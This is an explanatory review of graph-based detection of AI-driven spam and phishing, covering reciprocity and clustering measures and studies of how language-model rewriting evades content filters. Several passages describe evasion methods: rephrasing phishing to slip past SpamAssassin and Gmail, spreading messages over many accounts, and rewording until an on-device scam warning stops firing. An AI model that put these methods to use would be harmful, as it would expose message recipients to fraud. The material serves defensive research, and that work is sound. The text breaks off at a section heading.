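# Detecting AI-Driven Mass Outreach from Who Messages Whom

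## What is an interaction graph, and what can it show that text cannot?

Mass outreach is unsolicited contact with many people who have no prior tie to the sender. It can arrive by e-mail, as spam does, or through messaging apps and social networks, and its purpose may be fraud, advertising or political persuasion. Services mostly defend against it with content filters, which classify a message by its text, links or attachments. Filtering is easiest when the same text goes to a million addresses, and harder when a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a new message for each recipient. Outreach is AI-driven when such a model writes the messages or conducts the conversation.

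An interaction graph is a network drawn from metadata, the data about a message other than its content, such as sender, recipient and time. Its nodes are accounts, and its edges record that one account sent another a message. The graph shows who approaches whom, who answers, and whether the people approached are in touch with each other. Researchers have studied e-mail this way since the early 2000s, long before language models could write passable messages, partly because spammers already knew how to disguise their text.

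### From a mail log to a graph

Mail servers log the messages they handle. *Comparative Graph Theoretical Characterization of Networks of Spam and Legitimate Email*, by Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, uses the logs of one university department in Brazil. Each entry held the time, the sender's address, the list of recipients, the size, whether the connection was rejected, and the result from SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter. The graph needs only the sender, recipients and time.

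Suppose a message log has three lines. At 9:02 Ana writes to Ben and Carla, at 9:40 Ben writes to Ana, and at 10:15 Ana writes to Ben again. The graph has three nodes and three edges: Ana→Ben, Ana→Carla and Ben→Ana. The last message adds no new edge, and researchers handle such repeats differently. Lam and Yeung, in *A Learning Approach to Spam Detection based on Social Networks*, keep a message count on each edge, so Ana→Ben has a weight of 2. Moradi, Olovsson and Tsigas (2010), in *Analyzing the Social Structure and Dynamics of E-mail and Spam*, count any number of messages between two addresses as one edge.

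The edges have arrows because each message goes in only one direction, as Newman points out in *The structure and function of complex networks*. Some measures ignore the arrows and record only whether two accounts have been in contact. These measures leave out the most useful fact about Ana and Carla, which is that Carla never answered.

The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes another kind of e-mail network, in which an arrow runs from each person to everyone in their address book. This graph records who knows whom rather than who messages whom, so a spammer who writes to a million people might not appear in it.

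A message log also covers only part of a network. Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, built a graph of 59,912 addresses from 112 days of mail at Kiel University. The researchers knew every contact only for the 5,165 student accounts on the server. For the other addresses, they saw only the mail that passed through Kiel. Legitimate bulk senders were a problem even in this early graph, and the researchers removed three addresses, including the computer centre's, that had sent service mail to a large share of the students.

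### Two accounts, worked by hand

Suppose account X writes to six strangers who have never messaged one another, and one of them replies. Account Y writes to six colleagues, A to F, and everyone except F replies. Among the colleagues, A, B, C and D have all been in contact with one another, E has been in contact with A and B, and F only with A.

Write $O(x)$ for the set of accounts that $x$ has written to, and $I(x)$ for the set of accounts that have written to $x$. The out-degree is the number of different accounts written to:

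$$d_{out}(x) = |O(x)|$$

Both accounts have an out-degree of 6, and Y's would still be 6 after forty messages to the same colleagues, so out-degree doesn't distinguish them. It can even be misleading, since Lam and Yeung expect a spammer with a stable address to have a high out-degree, but one who forges a new address every few messages to have a lower out-degree than an ordinary user.

Reciprocity is the share of the accounts a sender wrote to that have also written to the sender:

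$$R(x) = \frac{|O(x) \cap I(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

For X this is 1/6, or about 0.17, and for Y it is 5/6, or about 0.83. The formula counts any message sent back as a reply, regardless of its content or timing. X's one answer counts in full even if it reads "stop writing to me", and so does a message that B sent to Y a week before Y wrote to B. If the log closes an hour after X and Y send their messages, both may well score zero.

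Other formulas go by the same name. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, start from the traditional measure for a whole network, the share $r$ of all edges that have a partner running the other way. X and its strangers have seven edges between them, two of which form a pair, so $r$ is 2/7 where X's own reciprocity is 1/6. Since two-way pairs turn up by chance more often where edges are dense, they correct for the density $\bar{a}$, the share of all possible edges that exist:

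$$\rho = \frac{r - \bar{a}}{1 - \bar{a}}$$

A score of zero then means no more two-way contact than chance would give. Gomes, Bettencourt and colleagues, in *Quantifying social vs. antisocial behavior in email networks*, instead compare the total number of messages an account receives with the total it sends. That measure is flawed because an account that sends a hundred cold messages and receives a hundred newsletters gets a perfect score.

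The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of an account's contacts who are also in contact with each other. It ignores arrows. With $k$ contacts there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and if $T$ of those pairs are in contact, then

$$C(x) = \frac{2T}{k(k-1)}$$

Six contacts can form fifteen pairs. None of X's pairs are in contact, so X has a clustering coefficient of 0. Nine of Y's pairs are in contact: six among A, B, C and D, two more that include E, and one more that includes F. Y's coefficient is therefore 9/15, or 0.6.

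Researchers calculate clustering for a whole network in different ways, which can give different results. Newman gives an example with five nodes, in which three form a triangle and one of the three has two further contacts who know nobody else. The mean of the individual values is 13/30, or 0.43, if the two outer nodes, which have no pairs of contacts, count as zero. Boykin and Roychowdhury (2004), in *Personal Email Networks*, leave such nodes out of the average, which would give 0.72 here. A third definition, three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (one node together with two of its contacts), gives 0.375. Comparing clustering values from different studies therefore tells us little, though comparisons within a study are sound.

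Clustering also requires more data than reciprocity does, because one has to know all the neighbours of every node. Gomes and colleagues call this clustering's most serious flaw. If Y's colleagues use a different mail provider, Y's provider has no record of the nine contacts among them, so it measures Y's clustering as 0, the same as X's. Reciprocity stays at 5/6, because every message it depends on passed through Y's own account.

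### Measures of the whole graph

Out-degree, reciprocity and clustering describe one sender. Other measures describe the network around the sender.

A connected component is a set of accounts that are all linked by chains of edges, and the largest is the giant component. Deleting Y from the example leaves the colleagues in one component, but deleting X leaves six isolated strangers. The test is much stricter when chains must follow the direction of the messages, because each account must then be able to reach every other. In a week of email traffic on a Swedish university backbone, Moradi and colleagues found 81% of all addresses in the giant component when they ignored direction, but under 1% in the largest component when they took it into account. They attributed the second figure partly to seeing less outgoing than incoming mail from their vantage point.

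Path length is the number of edges on the shortest chain between two accounts. Averaged over all pairs in a component of $N$ accounts, with $d(i,j)$ for the distance between $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

The average path is 36/21, or about 1.7 steps, in X's group and 27/21, or about 1.3 steps, in Y's. That is a small difference for two such unlike groups. Real e-mail networks have short paths too. Ebel and colleagues measured an average of 4.95 steps across a giant component of almost 57,000 addresses.

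The degree distribution records what fraction $n(k)$ of accounts have $k$ contacts. In many networks it follows a power law:

$$n(k) \propto k^{-\gamma}$$

Kiel's exponent was 1.81, which means that accounts with twice as many contacts were about three and a half times as rare. Such a distribution is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Most accounts have a handful of contacts and a few have hundreds, whereas in a network with randomly placed edges almost everyone would be near the average. If ordinary correspondence follows the line, a bulge away from it may be a sign of other kinds of traffic. The bulge describes the whole population, though, and does not identify any one sender.

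Evaluating a detector built on these measures requires three more terms. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive. When abuse is rare, even a small false-alarm rate makes precision low. For example, if 100 of 100,000 accounts are abusive, a detector that catches all of them and flags 1% of the rest has a precision of only about 9%.

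### Two other graphs that go by similar names

An interaction graph needs a log of direct messages, which an ordinary user does not have. Boykin and Roychowdhury wanted a filter that one person could run, so they built a graph from the email headers in a single inbox. If Bob writes to Alice and Charlotte and copies in David, Eve and the inbox's owner, the graph gains edges from Bob to each of the other four and leaves out the owner. If Alice later writes to Charlotte and copies in the owner, the new edge completes a triangle between Bob, Alice and Charlotte. Spam does not complete such triangles, because spammers do not write to one another and their recipients do not send each other emails that copy in the owner.

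This co-recipient graph depends on spammers addressing several people in one message, which they can stop doing. If X sends its six messages separately, X appears in each stranger's graph as an isolated dot, which the method ignores. The server log still shows six edges. Boykin and Roychowdhury anticipated this countermeasure, and an operator whose language model writes to each target individually would use it without intending to.

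A similarity network links accounts that behave alike, whether or not they message each other. For instance, *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) links two accounts when both repost the same post within a set time, from ten seconds to a day. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a more general method that starts from any shared trace, such as a link, an image or a profile description. Suppose X's operator runs a second account, Z, which writes to six other strangers. X and Z never write to each other, so the interaction graph has no edge between them, but a similarity network would link them if both sent the same web address in the same minute. According to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), this is why such networks suit the search for accounts that look unrelated.

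Confusing an interaction graph with a similarity network leads to reading the evidence backwards. A dense cluster in an interaction graph is reassuring because it suggests people who know each other, whereas one in a similarity network suggests that a single operator may be controlling many accounts. Panayiotou and colleagues stress, however, that protest movements and people passing on emergency information also act in sync.

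### The social-ties hypothesis

Graph-based spam detection assumes that legitimate e-mail follows social ties, while spam goes to people who do not know the sender or each other. Newman and Park, in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*, trace the high clustering of social networks to the groups that people belong to. Colleagues who all write to the same person, for example, also share an office. Lam and Yeung describe how spammers use programs to harvest addresses from websites, newsgroups and public directories, and cite a US Federal Trade Commission study in which more than 85% of addresses posted in such places received spam. People whose addresses appear on the same web page have no particular reason to know each other.

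The hypothesis predicts low reciprocity and low clustering, and either prediction can fail without the other. A fraudster who works through one firm's staff list writes to people who know each other well, so clustering will be high and only the missing replies will reveal the sender. Legitimate senders can also match both predictions. A newsletter that ten thousand readers asked for gets few replies and goes to people who have never met. Gomes and colleagues worried enough about mailing lists to remove anyone with fifty or more correspondents from their network of legitimate internal mail. The hypothesis also doesn't distinguish machines from people, so it might detect mass outreach, but not whether AI is behind it.

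Graph measures are useful when text can be generated because they don't depend on what a message says. X has an out-degree of 6 and a clustering of 0 whether it sends its six recipients copies of one advertisement or carefully personal letters. To change the clustering, X would have to choose different recipients, which means finding out who knows whom. Ramachandran and Feamster make a similar argument about spam in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, a study of more than 10 million spam messages. They argue that spammers can alter the text with almost no effort, but that altering where and how the mail is sent is harder. They were concerned with internet addresses and routing, not contacts, so their data support the argument about graphs only by analogy.

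Senders can easily evade graph-based detection too. X can spread its six messages over six accounts, each with an out-degree of 1 and an undefined clustering coefficient, and Gomes and colleagues already found that spammers switched addresses frequently. Better text can also raise reciprocity, because recipients read the messages before deciding whether to reply. If better letters get X four replies instead of one, its reciprocity rises from 0.17 to 0.67, a little below Y's, while its clustering stays at 0.

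## How far does generated text defeat content filters?

Test results for content filters on generated text vary widely with the kind of filter and with what it can examine besides the wording. The case for graph-based detection rests partly on the claim that content filters stop working once a language model writes each message afresh, and that claim is easy to overstate.

### How a filter judges a message

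The oldest filter design is a list of rules. Each suspicious pattern that a message matches raises its score, and the filter marks anything above a threshold as spam (Tang and Li, 2025, *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*). People write the rules and have to keep revising them as spammers adapt.

A trained classifier derives its criteria from messages that people have already sorted. The classic version, Naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in unwanted and in legitimate mail. Suppose "urgent" occurs in 20% of phishing messages (which impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money) and in 1% of legitimate ones. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, then

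$$P(\text{phishing} \mid \text{urgent}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.5}{0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.95$$

If "account update" occurs in 6% of phishing messages and 4% of legitimate ones, it gives a phishing probability of only 0.6. Naive Bayes treats words as independent and multiplies their odds, so two words as telling as "urgent" make phishing 400 times as likely as not, while two as weak as "account update" make it only 2.25 times as likely. The method worked on early spam because, according to *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000), spam was a distinctive genre, often about things that legitimate mail rarely mentioned.

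A developer can turn a language model into a filter by training it further on labelled messages, or can ask a chatbot whether a message is suspicious. Either way the classification depends on word order and context, so "we will never ask for your password" need not count as a request for a password. Tang and Li trained two older models, BERT and GPT-2, and found that they worked well but that spammers could fool them by inserting words typical of legitimate mail. Their filters cut each message to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so a sentence inserted near the top displaced much of the spam. A filter given the whole message may be harder to fool.

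Filters in use combine these methods. SpamAssassin uses both rules and a Bayesian classifier, and also examines the headers, which record a message's sender and route.

### What fluent text hides

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to rephrase phishing messages without urgency, deadlines, generic greetings or sums of money, and to address the recipient by name. In their example, a threat to block an account within 24 hours became a polite notice that an upgrade was available. GPT-4o replaced phrases like "royal family" and "large payment" with "membership" and "confirmation". In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared vocabularies and found the same shift, with generated phishing sharing more of its wording with legitimate mail than older phishing did.

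Rewriting also removes the repetition that makes bulk mail easy to filter. It works less well against methods that compare meaning, which researchers use on reworded influence campaigns.

The purpose of a message is harder to hide. Afane and colleagues told the model to ask for the same information as the original, and the upgrade notice still has its link. A fraudster eventually needs the recipient to click, pay or disclose something. Sender authentication also still works when the text is generated. Under the Sender Policy Framework, for example, a domain's owner publishes which servers may send its mail, and better wording does not help a forged bank address pass that check. But a fraudster can register a look-alike domain and authenticate it, or open with a harmless question and leave the link for the third message. That opening question contains very little that a content filter could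 detect.

### How much spam is AI-written?

The largest measurement is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago working with the security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda had detected as spam or fraud, and estimate that language models generated at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. The figure was 14% for business e-mail compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer.

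Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a given message, so Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) uses older mail to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. The team assumed that people wrote all the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so anything an AI-text detector flags in that mail counts as a false alarm. If the detector flags, say, 1% of spam from mid-2022 and 51% from April 2025, false alarms cannot explain much of the difference. The team ran three detectors and based its headline figures on the most precise one, which is why it reports them as "at least" a given percentage.

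The method is sensible, but if human spammers changed their topics or style after 2022, the false-alarm rate could have risen without anyone noticing. The count also probably includes messages that a person drafted and a model polished, since Hao and colleagues found evidence of polishing. The figure is more than a year and a half old.

The sample contains only spam that one company, Barracuda, had already caught. About half of it was AI-written, so generated text often fails to get through. The study can't measure how much did get through, because those messages are not in the data.

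The caught messages suggest that spammers were using the models modestly. Barracuda reports that the generated messages were more formal than human ones and had fewer errors, but were no more or less urgent. Some were reworded versions of a single message, apparently to test which wording worked best. Hao told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly wanted to evade filters and reduce errors. Asaf Cidon, one of the study's professors, said that AI-generated spam was no cause for panic yet, because effective defences exist as long as the deception stays in the text (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

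Models can personalise messages as well as polish them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares e-mails that models wrote from people's public social media posts with 3,937 real messages from an anti-phishing blocklist. The generated e-mails scored 75–92% on personalisation and the real ones 8.6%. Part of that gap may come from the comparison set. Three language models had classified the real messages as spear-phishing (phishing tailored to its target), but the messages' low score suggests that many were ordinary phishing.

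### Tests of filters on generated mail

Josten and Weis (2024) report the most alarming result in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, where SpamAssassin passed 73.7% of the spam that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rephrased. They started from 2,399 old spam messages, kept those that SpamAssassin caught, and asked the model to make the body less aggressive while preserving every link. They ran the test once with the original headers, changing only the dates and anonymising the addresses, and once with almost all headers removed.

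The 73.7% comes from the version without headers, where 101 of 137 rewritten messages got past SpamAssassin. With headers, 107 of 1,135 did, or 9.4%. The sample without headers was small because SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of that spam in its original wording. The filter was relying much more on the headers than on the prose. Rephrasing still had an effect of its own, since swapping individual spam-like words for milder ones got at most 0.4% past the filter.

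Neither figure transfers directly to current mail, because the corpus is about twenty years old. Its headers also came from real spam runs, so an operator with a clean account and a properly configured server would probably do better than 9.4%. At about 0.17 cents per message, the cost of rewriting is no obstacle. GPT-3.5 refused a fifth to a quarter of the requests and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, but an operator can choose a more compliant model.

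Afane and colleagues tested a wider range of filters: Gmail, SpamAssassin, the commercial product Proofpoint, three classifiers based on word statistics and five language models. They used 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate messages from two older collections. Accuracy fell for every detector, including the language models, when the phishing messages were rephrased. The rephrasing was a deliberate attack, since the prompt asked for text designed to bypass detectors. To test Gmail, they sent the messages to their own test accounts, which probably produced little of the volume and few of the complaints that real mass outreach generates.

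In some of these results, the age of the training mail matters as much as whether the test mail was generated. A filter trained on mail from the early 2000s will do badly on recent mail, whoever wrote it. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, whose own benchmark appears below, cite an experiment in which such classifiers lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on a modern collection where both the phishing and the valid mail were generated.

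#### Asking about persuasion instead of wording

Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection*, tried to avoid depending on vocabulary. They asked three language models seven questions about each e-mail, such as whether it conveys urgency, flatters the reader or contains a suspicious link. Each model answered each question with a probability, so every e-mail became a list of 21 numbers. A simple classifier labelled each new e-mail according to the five most similar ones in its training data, which contained legitimate mail and traditional phishing but no generated spear-phishing.

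The test set had 333 generated spear-phishing e-mails and 999 legitimate ones. The method caught 96% of the spear-phishing (its recall) with a precision of 87%, and wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate mail. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 91%. When the researchers replaced the 21 numbers with standard numerical summaries of the text, the same classifier caught between 4% and 63% of the spear-phishing.

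The researchers wrote some of the questions after looking at what their spear-phishing generator produced, so the test was less blind than it appears from the training data. The mix of mail is also unrealistic, with one attack for every three legitimate messages. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would mean that only about 2% of flagged messages were attacks.

One of the missed e-mails looked like an ordinary business conversation and contained a shortened link. When the models were asked whether the link was suspicious, the outputs were 0 for GPT-3.5, 0.5 for GPT-4 and 0.8 for Gemini Pro. The wording of the e-mail was not suspicious, so detection depended on the link, and the models could not see where it led.

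*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) also used language models as detectors, on 381 e-mails. The models did significantly better when asked whether an e-mail was suspicious than when asked for its intention. Only 18 of the e-mails were legitimate, so a single false alarm would move the false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points. The same study also tested how people respond to phishing e-mails that a filter might miss. Among 101 participants, 54% clicked the link in fully automated phishing e-mails, the same rate as for e-mails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group of existing scam e-mails.

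#### Phishing is easier to recognise than spam

The PhishFuzzer benchmark separates phishing from ordinary spam, which most earlier collections do not. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 real messages, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations, giving 19,800 generated messages. Some of these are valid mail, so a filter that treats machine-written prose as a sign of abuse would wrongly flag them.

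Two language models then classified all 23,100 messages as phishing, spam or valid. They had only the subject and body in the basic setting, and also the sender, links and attachment names in the full setting.

| Model | Setting | Phishing F1 | Spam F1 | Share of spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Basic | 0.893 | 0.387 | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Full | 0.917 | 0.310 | 19.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Basic | 0.939 | 0.428 | 28.7% |
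| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Full | 0.958 | 0.383 | 24.7% |

Qwen was less accurate on the AI-reworded variants than on the original messages, but Gemini was up to two points more accurate. Using the text alone, Gemini mistook only 33 phishing messages for valid mail. The variants were not written to evade filters, so they are an easier test than Afane and colleagues' rephrased phishing.

Both models, however, classified most spam as valid, and the extra information made this worse. The study's design may explain part of this. A language model had filled in many of the missing links and attachment names, and its instructions required deceptive domains for phishing variants but allowed genuine company domains for spam and valid mail. The added details could therefore help identify phishing while making spam look trustworthy.

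### When the server has no text

On a service with end-to-end encryption, the server cannot filter by content, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The server still handles some metadata, but any check of the text has to happen on a user's phone.

WhatsApp is trying this with Scam Alert, which its owner, Meta, described in August 2026 as it began a limited beta release. Users who opt in download a small model that classifies incoming messages from people who are not in their contacts. Meta trained it on conversations that users had reported as scams. If the model rates a message as a likely scam, the user sees a warning in the chat, which the other person cannot see. The user can block or report the sender, carry on, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there.

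No message text leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. Meta receives only totals, with random noise added, of how many warnings appeared and how users responded. It has published no accuracy figures, and the totals will measure accuracy imperfectly, because a victim who believes the scammer and marks the chat as trusted looks like a false alarm. Meta also publishes the model so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams. Scammers could presumably test messages against it too, using a language model to reword an opening message until no warning appears.

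Scam Alert does use one fact that rewording cannot change, the sender's absence from the recipient's contacts. But each phone can check only its own conversations, so it cannot detect that the same account has written to five thousand other strangers.

### Where "defeat" is too strong

Generated text defeats filters that rely on word frequencies in the body, especially filters trained on old mail when the sender deliberately rewrites messages. It doesn't defeat phishing detection in general. Good language-model classifiers still caught most of the generated phishing in these tests, and rewriting the body doesn't change the evidence in headers and links. There is less evidence on opening messages that contain no link or request, since almost all of these tests used complete e-mails.

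Content filters have trouble with ordinary spam even when a person wrote every word. Toth and colleagues point out that the value of a promotional e-mail or a conference invitation depends on the recipient. The same invitation can be spam to someone who has never heard of the organiser and welcome to someone who attended last year. A filter that examines only the message cannot tell these cases apart. The difference lies in the earlier contact between sender and recipient, which an interaction graph records.

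## How do spam and legitimate e-mail differ as graphs?

The clearest differences between spam and legitimate e-mail are that recipients almost never answer spam, and that a spammer's recipients are less likely to be in contact with each other than an ordinary user's. Out-degree, path length and the shape of the degree distribution are less useful. They differ only a little, or in opposite directions from one study to the next, often because the researchers collected their mail at different points in the network. All the measurements date from 2012 or earlier, so they describe bulk mail from before language models.

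### Three places to collect e-mail

Gomes and colleagues used the logs of their university department's mail server, which handled 615,102 messages, including 278,522 spam messages, between 18 November and 31 December 2004. The server handled the mail of the department's own users, but it recorded an outsider's messages only when they went to someone in the department.

Boykin and Roychowdhury collected message headers from two people's inboxes, one over six weeks and the other over five. They used the co-recipient graph, which links addresses that appear in the same header.

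*Towards Modeling Legitimate and Unsolicited Email Traffic Using Social Network Properties* (Moradi, Olovsson and Tsigas, 2012) uses the largest dataset. The researchers recorded the mail crossing a backbone link of the Swedish university network during two 14-day periods a year apart. In the larger recording, receiving servers refused 16.3 million of the 19.3 million incoming messages before delivery, which left about 1.3 million legitimate messages and 1.7 million spam. The researchers built separate graphs from the legitimate messages and the spam. The link carried no mail sent within a single university, and much of the outgoing traffic took other routes.

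A content filter, SpamAssassin, labeled the spam in both the Brazilian and the Swedish data, so any spam it missed counts as legitimate. At the Swedish researchers' own university, SpamAssassin caught 91.4% of the spam that got past the blacklists. If it did equally well on the backbone traffic, roughly one in eight of the incoming "legitimate" messages in the larger recording was really spam. These errors probably make the published differences between spam and legitimate e-mail a little too small, and the best-written spam is the most likely to be mislabeled.

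The table shows the Brazilian department, one of the two inboxes and the larger Swedish recording. Each cell gives the legitimate figure first and the spam figure second.

| Measure (legitimate / spam) | Brazilian department | One inbox | Swedish backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of graph | 94,985 / 170,664 sender addresses | 266 / 3,560 addresses | 859,623 / 1,795,197 addresses |
| Mean out-degree | 3.56 / 1.63 | not measured | not reported |
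| Mean number of contacts, ignoring direction | not reported | not reported | 2.5 / 2.8 |
| Reciprocity | much higher for legitimate mail | not measured | not measured |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0 | 0.0099 / 0.0016 |
| Average path length | no clear difference | not reported | 7.0 / 8.5 |
| Share of addresses in the giant component | no clear difference | not comparable | 73% / 54% |
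| Power-law exponent | 1.36 / 1.50 | 1.52 / 1.8 to 2.0 | 2.7 / no power law |

The clustering figures are comparable only within a column, because the Brazilian average leaves out addresses with a single contact and the Swedish team's formula divides by all addresses. The data from the backbone link also lack most of the messages that would complete a triangle, since mail between colleagues on the same campus doesn't cross the link.

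### Why the spammers had the lower out-degree

In the department's logs, the mean out-degree of spam senders was less than half that of legitimate senders, mainly because each node in the graph is an address and spammers change addresses constantly. The 278,522 spam messages came from 170,664 different addresses. If a spammer sends 10,000 messages from 6,000 invented addresses, the graph contains 6,000 nodes with one or two contacts each instead of a single node with 10,000. *Improving Spam Detection Based on Structural Similarity*, a study of mail arriving at a large Brazilian university, reports that many spam sender names look like random strings of characters, so it identifies senders by domain instead of by full address.

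The department also received only part of each mailing. A spammer who writes to a million people, three of them in the department, has an out-degree of 3 in the department's logs. Gomes and colleagues suspect that this is why no spam address had a recipient list as long as the longest legitimate ones.

The comparison is also uneven because the server recorded the department's own mail in full. The published means, 3.56 for legitimate senders and 1.63 for spam senders, seem to count messages rather than different recipients, since dividing the number of messages by the number of sender addresses gives almost exactly those figures. Five messages to one colleague would then count as five, though they add only one to a sender's out-degree. The department's 1,319 legitimate addresses averaged more than 110 messages each, compared with 2.0 for legitimate addresses outside the department and 1.6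 for outside spam addresses. Most of the gap between the published means therefore comes from the department's own addresses.

A different log from the same university gives the opposite result. Gomes's doctoral thesis, *Análise e Modelagem do Comportamento dos Spammers e dos Usuários Legítimos* (2006), analyses 360,000 messages that arrived at the university's border server over eight days. The typical spammer wrote to about twice as many different recipients as the typical legitimate sender, and some 15% of spam messages had more than one recipient, against 5% of legitimate messages. The results probably differ because this log contained only arriving mail, so it had few insiders with a full record to raise the legitimate average.

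The Swedish data are consistent with the thesis, though the difference is small. Addresses averaged 2.8 contacts in the spam graph and 2.5 in the legitimate graph. In the smaller recording, the averages were 3.6 and 3.0.

The studies agree more about the largest senders. According to the thesis, the department's logs contain almost no spam addresses with more than 400 recipients. On the Swedish backbone, Moradi and colleagues found that the addresses with the highest out-degrees had mostly sent legitimate mail, for example to mailing lists. A rule that flagged the addresses with the most recipients would therefore catch mostly legitimate senders.

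### Missing replies

Gomes and colleagues found that reciprocity separated spam senders from legitimate ones more clearly than any other structural measure they plotted. To identify the unanswered senders, they compared the addresses that had written to each account with the addresses it had written to. They call the addresses that appear in only one of these two groups the account's asymmetry set. For example, if an account has received e-mail from forty addresses and has written to thirty-five of them and nobody else, its asymmetry set contains the other five.

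The number of spam addresses in an account's asymmetry set correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the number of spam addresses that had written to it. The researchers conclude that people almost never reply to spam. They attribute most of the exceptions to forgery, where a spammer uses a real person's address and the logs also contain that person's genuine correspondence. Of the 733 addresses inside the department that appeared to send spam, 139 also sent legitimate mail and were probably real users whose addresses had been forged. The rest appeared to send only spam and probably did not exist.

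Spam addresses also tend to have lower PageRank than legitimate ones, because hardly anyone writes to them, even to reply. PageRank measures how often a random walk visits each address. At each step, the walk usually moves to an address that the current one has written to, but 15% of the time it jumps to a random address. PageRank uses the whole graph, but it mostly detects the same lack of replies as reciprocity.

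Gomes and colleagues returned to the question in *Quantifying social vs. antisocial behavior in email networks*, using a thirty-day log of 562,664 messages. They measured the balance between messages sent and received on a scale from 0 (entirely one-sided) to 1 (perfectly even). The average was 0.033 in the legitimate network, more than 400 times the spam network's 0.00007. Among users inside the department, the averages were 0.28 for legitimate mail and 0.06 for spam.

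The ratio is large, but the legitimate network's average of 0.033 is itself close to zero, so fewer than 7% of its accounts can have scored 0.5 or more. Most legitimate accounts therefore had one-sided traffic too, perhaps because they belonged to newsletters or to people who wrote once and needed no answer. This makes a reply much more informative than the absence of one. If someone in the department has already written to an address, its next message is very probably legitimate. Gomes and colleagues propose using this in a filter. An address that nobody there has written to may belong to a spammer or to a legitimate stranger.

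### Clustering

All three groups found lower clustering in spam than in legitimate e-mail. The legitimate figure was twice the spam figure in the Brazilian department and about six times as high in both Swedish recordings. In a 2010 report on an earlier Swedish recording, Moradi and colleagues calculated clustering separately for each day of one week. The legitimate network's coefficient was between 9 and 22 times that of the spam network on all seven days, including the weekend, when there was much less legitimate mail.

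The size of the gap in clustering depends on which messages the graph contains. In the first Brazilian study, the average of 0.08 for spam senders comes from a graph of all mail, both legitimate and spam. If a spammer writes to two colleagues who e-mail each other, the three form a triangle, which raises the spammer's clustering. Gomes and colleagues later put the two kinds of mail in separate networks and found average clustering of 0.137 for legitimate mail and 0.026 for spam. The Swedish team also separated them. Separate networks show the contrast better, but building them requires mail that has already been sorted. A service looking for unknown spammers has only the mixed graph, where the gap is smaller.

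The later Brazilian study also gives the share of addresses with a clustering coefficient of exactly zero:

| Network | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including outsiders | 61% | 81% |
| Users inside the department | 25% | 73% |

A filter that flagged every address with zero clustering as spam would therefore flag most of the legitimate addresses in the full network and a quarter of those belonging to insiders. The department could see little of the e-mail between an outsider's contacts, so a low value often reflects missing data. Gomes and colleagues say that low clustering is not enough to associate an address with spam.

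#### The large spam component

In the inbox that Boykin and Roychowdhury examined most closely, the largest component had 3,560 addresses and came entirely from spam. No two neighbours of any address in it were linked to each other. The second largest component, with 266 addresses, was the user's social circle and had a clustering coefficient of 0.67.

Unrelated spam has no triangles. It forms one huge component instead of hundreds of small ones because spammers sorted their lists alphabetically. A message to adam@mail.com would also go to alex@ and arthur@, and another spammer with a similar list would reach some of the same people. Each shared recipient joins two groups into one. Spam messages had 3.87 recipients on average, compared with 1.71 for legitimate ones.

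Boykin and Roychowdhury estimated how quickly this happens. If each message goes to $l$ addresses chosen at random from the $k$ nearest to the user in alphabetical order, the groups should start to merge after roughly

$$\frac{k}{l^2}$$

messages. With $l = 3.87$ and 1,000 nearby addresses, that is about 67 messages, which the owner of this inbox would have received within a few days.

Their classifier labelled a component as spam if its clustering was below 0.01 and as friends if it was above 0.1, and left out components that were too small or that a single message could have produced. Across both inboxes it classified 53% of 9,529 messages, all correctly, and left the rest undecided. It identified 37% of the spam and 54% of the legitimate mail in one inbox, and 73% of the spam and 23% of the legitimate mail in the other. Some of the undecided legitimate mail was probably ordinary one-to-one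 correspondence. The method removes the inbox's owner from the graph, so a friend who writes only to the owner becomes a node with no links.

### Does spam follow a power law?

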